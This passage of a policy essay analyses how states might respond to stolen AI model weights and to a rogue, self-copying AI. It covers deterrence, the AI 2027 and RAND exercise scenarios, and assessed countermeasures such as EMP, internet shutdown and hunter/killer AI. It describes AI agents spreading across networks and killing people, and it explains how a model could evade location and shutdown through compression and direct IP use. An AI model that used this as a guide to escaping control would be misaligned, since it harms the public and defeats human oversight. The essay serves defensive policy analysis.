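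### Would retaliation work?

Retaliation makes sense if officials know who the thief is, if it would stop the use of the copy or deter the next theft, and if they can keep the conflict from growing. A Just Security article argues for government action against distillation on the grounds that the state has an interest, separate from the companies', in keeping advanced abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That argument applies even more strongly to the theft of weights.

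Officials may well identify the thief if they have months and a good source inside the other government. They are less likely to do so within days, when political pressure to respond is greatest.

Stopping the use of a copy is harder, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A terabyte of weights fits into the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model, it would fit on one. Export controls can't keep a state from obtaining 13 chips, but they could limit how many copies it runs at once. That would hinder a thief that wants the model to do research on a large scale, but not one that wants help with a single weapon.

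Deterring the next theft is a more realistic aim. A thief that weighs costs and benefits will hold back if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain. Suppose a stolen model is worth $2 billion to the thief and there is a 30 per cent chance that the victim identifies and punishes it. The penalty must then exceed

$2 billion / 0.3 ≈ $6.7 billion.

These numbers are invented, and a government that thinks its security depends on the model may accept a much larger penalty. The victim must also threaten something it isn't already doing. If the United States has already cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips for other reasons, it can't threaten to do so over stolen weights, though it could offer to relax the controls in return for restraint. Better security reduces the thief's chance of success without any of these difficulties.

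A state can limit escalation most easily with a modest response that resembles what governments usually do about spying, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions. Even then, it can't control how the other country replies. China threatened countermeasures over distillation before the United States had imposed any penalty for it. By November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new chip restrictions as a test of the two countries' fragile détente. Attacking computers in another country would be much riskier, especially if that country's military also used them.

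### The stolen model in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario written as a forecasting exercise. In February 2027 of the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company, OpenBrain. A monitoring agent notices an unusual transfer, the company informs the White House, and the signs clearly point to a state.

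The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the weights. They do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a closely guarded site and cut the site's outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent starts working to run the stolen model.

In the story, retaliation fails even though officials know exactly who the thief is. That result is not evidence about the real world, because the Chinese site's level of protection was made up for the story. But it is plausible that the site would be well protected, since a state planning to steal a leading model has time to prepare for the response before it acts. The White House's other reaction in the story, adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, would probably do more to prevent a second theft.

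### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and could go as far as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes. Because each state would expect sabotage, none should make the attempt.

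Under this proposal, rivals need to know who is using a stolen model to seek dominance, but not who stole it. That removes much of the attribution problem, but rivals must still judge how close a project is to a dangerous result, which is probably just as hard. The threat is aimed at huge data centres that are difficult to hide. It would work much less well against a stolen model on a few dozen chips, and it gives the thief a reason to spread copies over many sites.

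RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), they doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and that sabotage would work reliably. Mueller has since helped develop an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which would make the United States more resilient whether or not it wins the race to advanced AI. This would help if weights were stolen, because better-protected hospitals and power grids are safer from any thief, including one nobody ever identifies.

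Besides deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. This is sensible because threats against data centres won't deter a terrorist group that has none.

### When there is no state to deter

States can't sanction or indict a model running uncontrolled on many machines, and officials might not realise at first that they are dealing with one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested this situation in 2025. Current and former officials and outside analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers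 were AI agents spreading through networks around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue model, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could have lost it China's help when it needed that help a week later. The players also looked for measures that would be right in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Four exercises with invited players can't predict what a real government would do, but any government would face the conflict between the two responses.

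*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses what the United States could do at short notice and without other countries' help if an uncontrolled model threatened humanity or the survival of the government.

| Option | Intended effect | Cost to bystanders | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which produce an electromagnetic pulse | Damage the electronics the model needs | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear war | Highly uncertain and perhaps not viable |
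| Global internet shutdown | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | Very difficult, and unlikely to be complete |
| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up computing power | Leave the model too little computing power | Other people's computers slow down or fail | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer AI" | Find the copies and delete them | It could escape human control itself | Speculative, though relatively more promising |

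The electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may be similarly well shielded. The pulse might therefore do more damage to the power grid than to the chips running the model. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack on them and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

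An internet shutdown would leave existing copies running and take away the network people need to coordinate their removal. Vermeer examined the option of disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The United States has some advantage because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are headquartered there. But stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable model could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

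Software that hunts the model would spare the power grid and could run on far more computing power than a model that has to steal its own. However, if the software had enough freedom to compete with a rogue model, it might itself be uncontrollable, and restricting it enough to keep it safe might make it too weak to compete. Vermeer concluded that none of the options was likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis was therefore essential.

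The assessment deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thought would probably be better when officials know where the copies are. Officials could often locate copies of a one-terabyte model, because running one takes 13 suitable chips and few people outside data centres own that many. Hosting companies could then switch off the copies one by one. If the model could be compressed enough to run on a single chip, officials would have far more places to search.

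### Who could give the order?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president's authority to shut down the internet is much less clear. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications during a war or the threat of one, but it long predates the internet, and lawyers disagree about how far those powers reach. The act gives the president no authority over operators in other countries.

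The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not fill this gap. According to DW, the bill would still depend on private companies' cooperation even if it passed. A developer can also throttle only the systems it controls, so the technical ability the bill requires would not work against a copy on someone else's server.

If a copy is running abroad, the government of that country has authority over the machines. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it. The practical course is to ask the host country to switch off the machines, which requires knowing whom to contact. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on its existing system for managing emergencies. The paper puts more weight on preventing AI disasters than on limiting the damage.

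### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a first step on 25 September 2026, when the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree in substance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

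In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the new line between the US and China as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments had not publicly explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

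Binding joint procedures seem unlikely for now. At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Bessent, they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that agreement does not cover a model that has escaped from a company.

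*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers a more detailed plan for a voluntary channel that would carry only technical information about incidents and stay in regular use between emergencies. It would cover loss of control and theft by third parties, but the two governments would handle attacks attributed to either of them outside the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to talk regularly before they need to. In September, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to share their concerns about losing control of models.

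Excluding attacks by either state makes the plan easier to accept, but nobody may know who is responsible when the first alert arrives. It would be better to allow alerts about any uncontrolled copy and move the matter to another channel if evidence later points to one of the two governments. Existing crisis lines give some reason for optimism. According to a 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline, American officials reportedly used a military line in 2020 to reassure China, which feared a surprise attack.

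A developer's government would still hesitate to use the line after a theft. If China was the thief, it would learn from the call that the Americans had noticed. Otherwise, Chinese intelligence would learn that there was an uncontrolled copy of a leading American model, perhaps on a server in China. The caller could leave out the model's name and abilities, give only the server's address, and ask China to freeze the server and preserve the evidence.

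The line would also have to be fast. In the earlier example, where the thief has a 50 per cent chance of making another copy each hour, a request that takes six hours to reach a Chinese host has less than a 2 per cent chance of arriving before the next copy is made. Agreeing in advance on what an alert must contain and who may order a host to act would shorten the delay. If copies are already spreading, a call could still help each government find those on its own territory and keep either from mistaking a rogue model's actions for an attack by the other.
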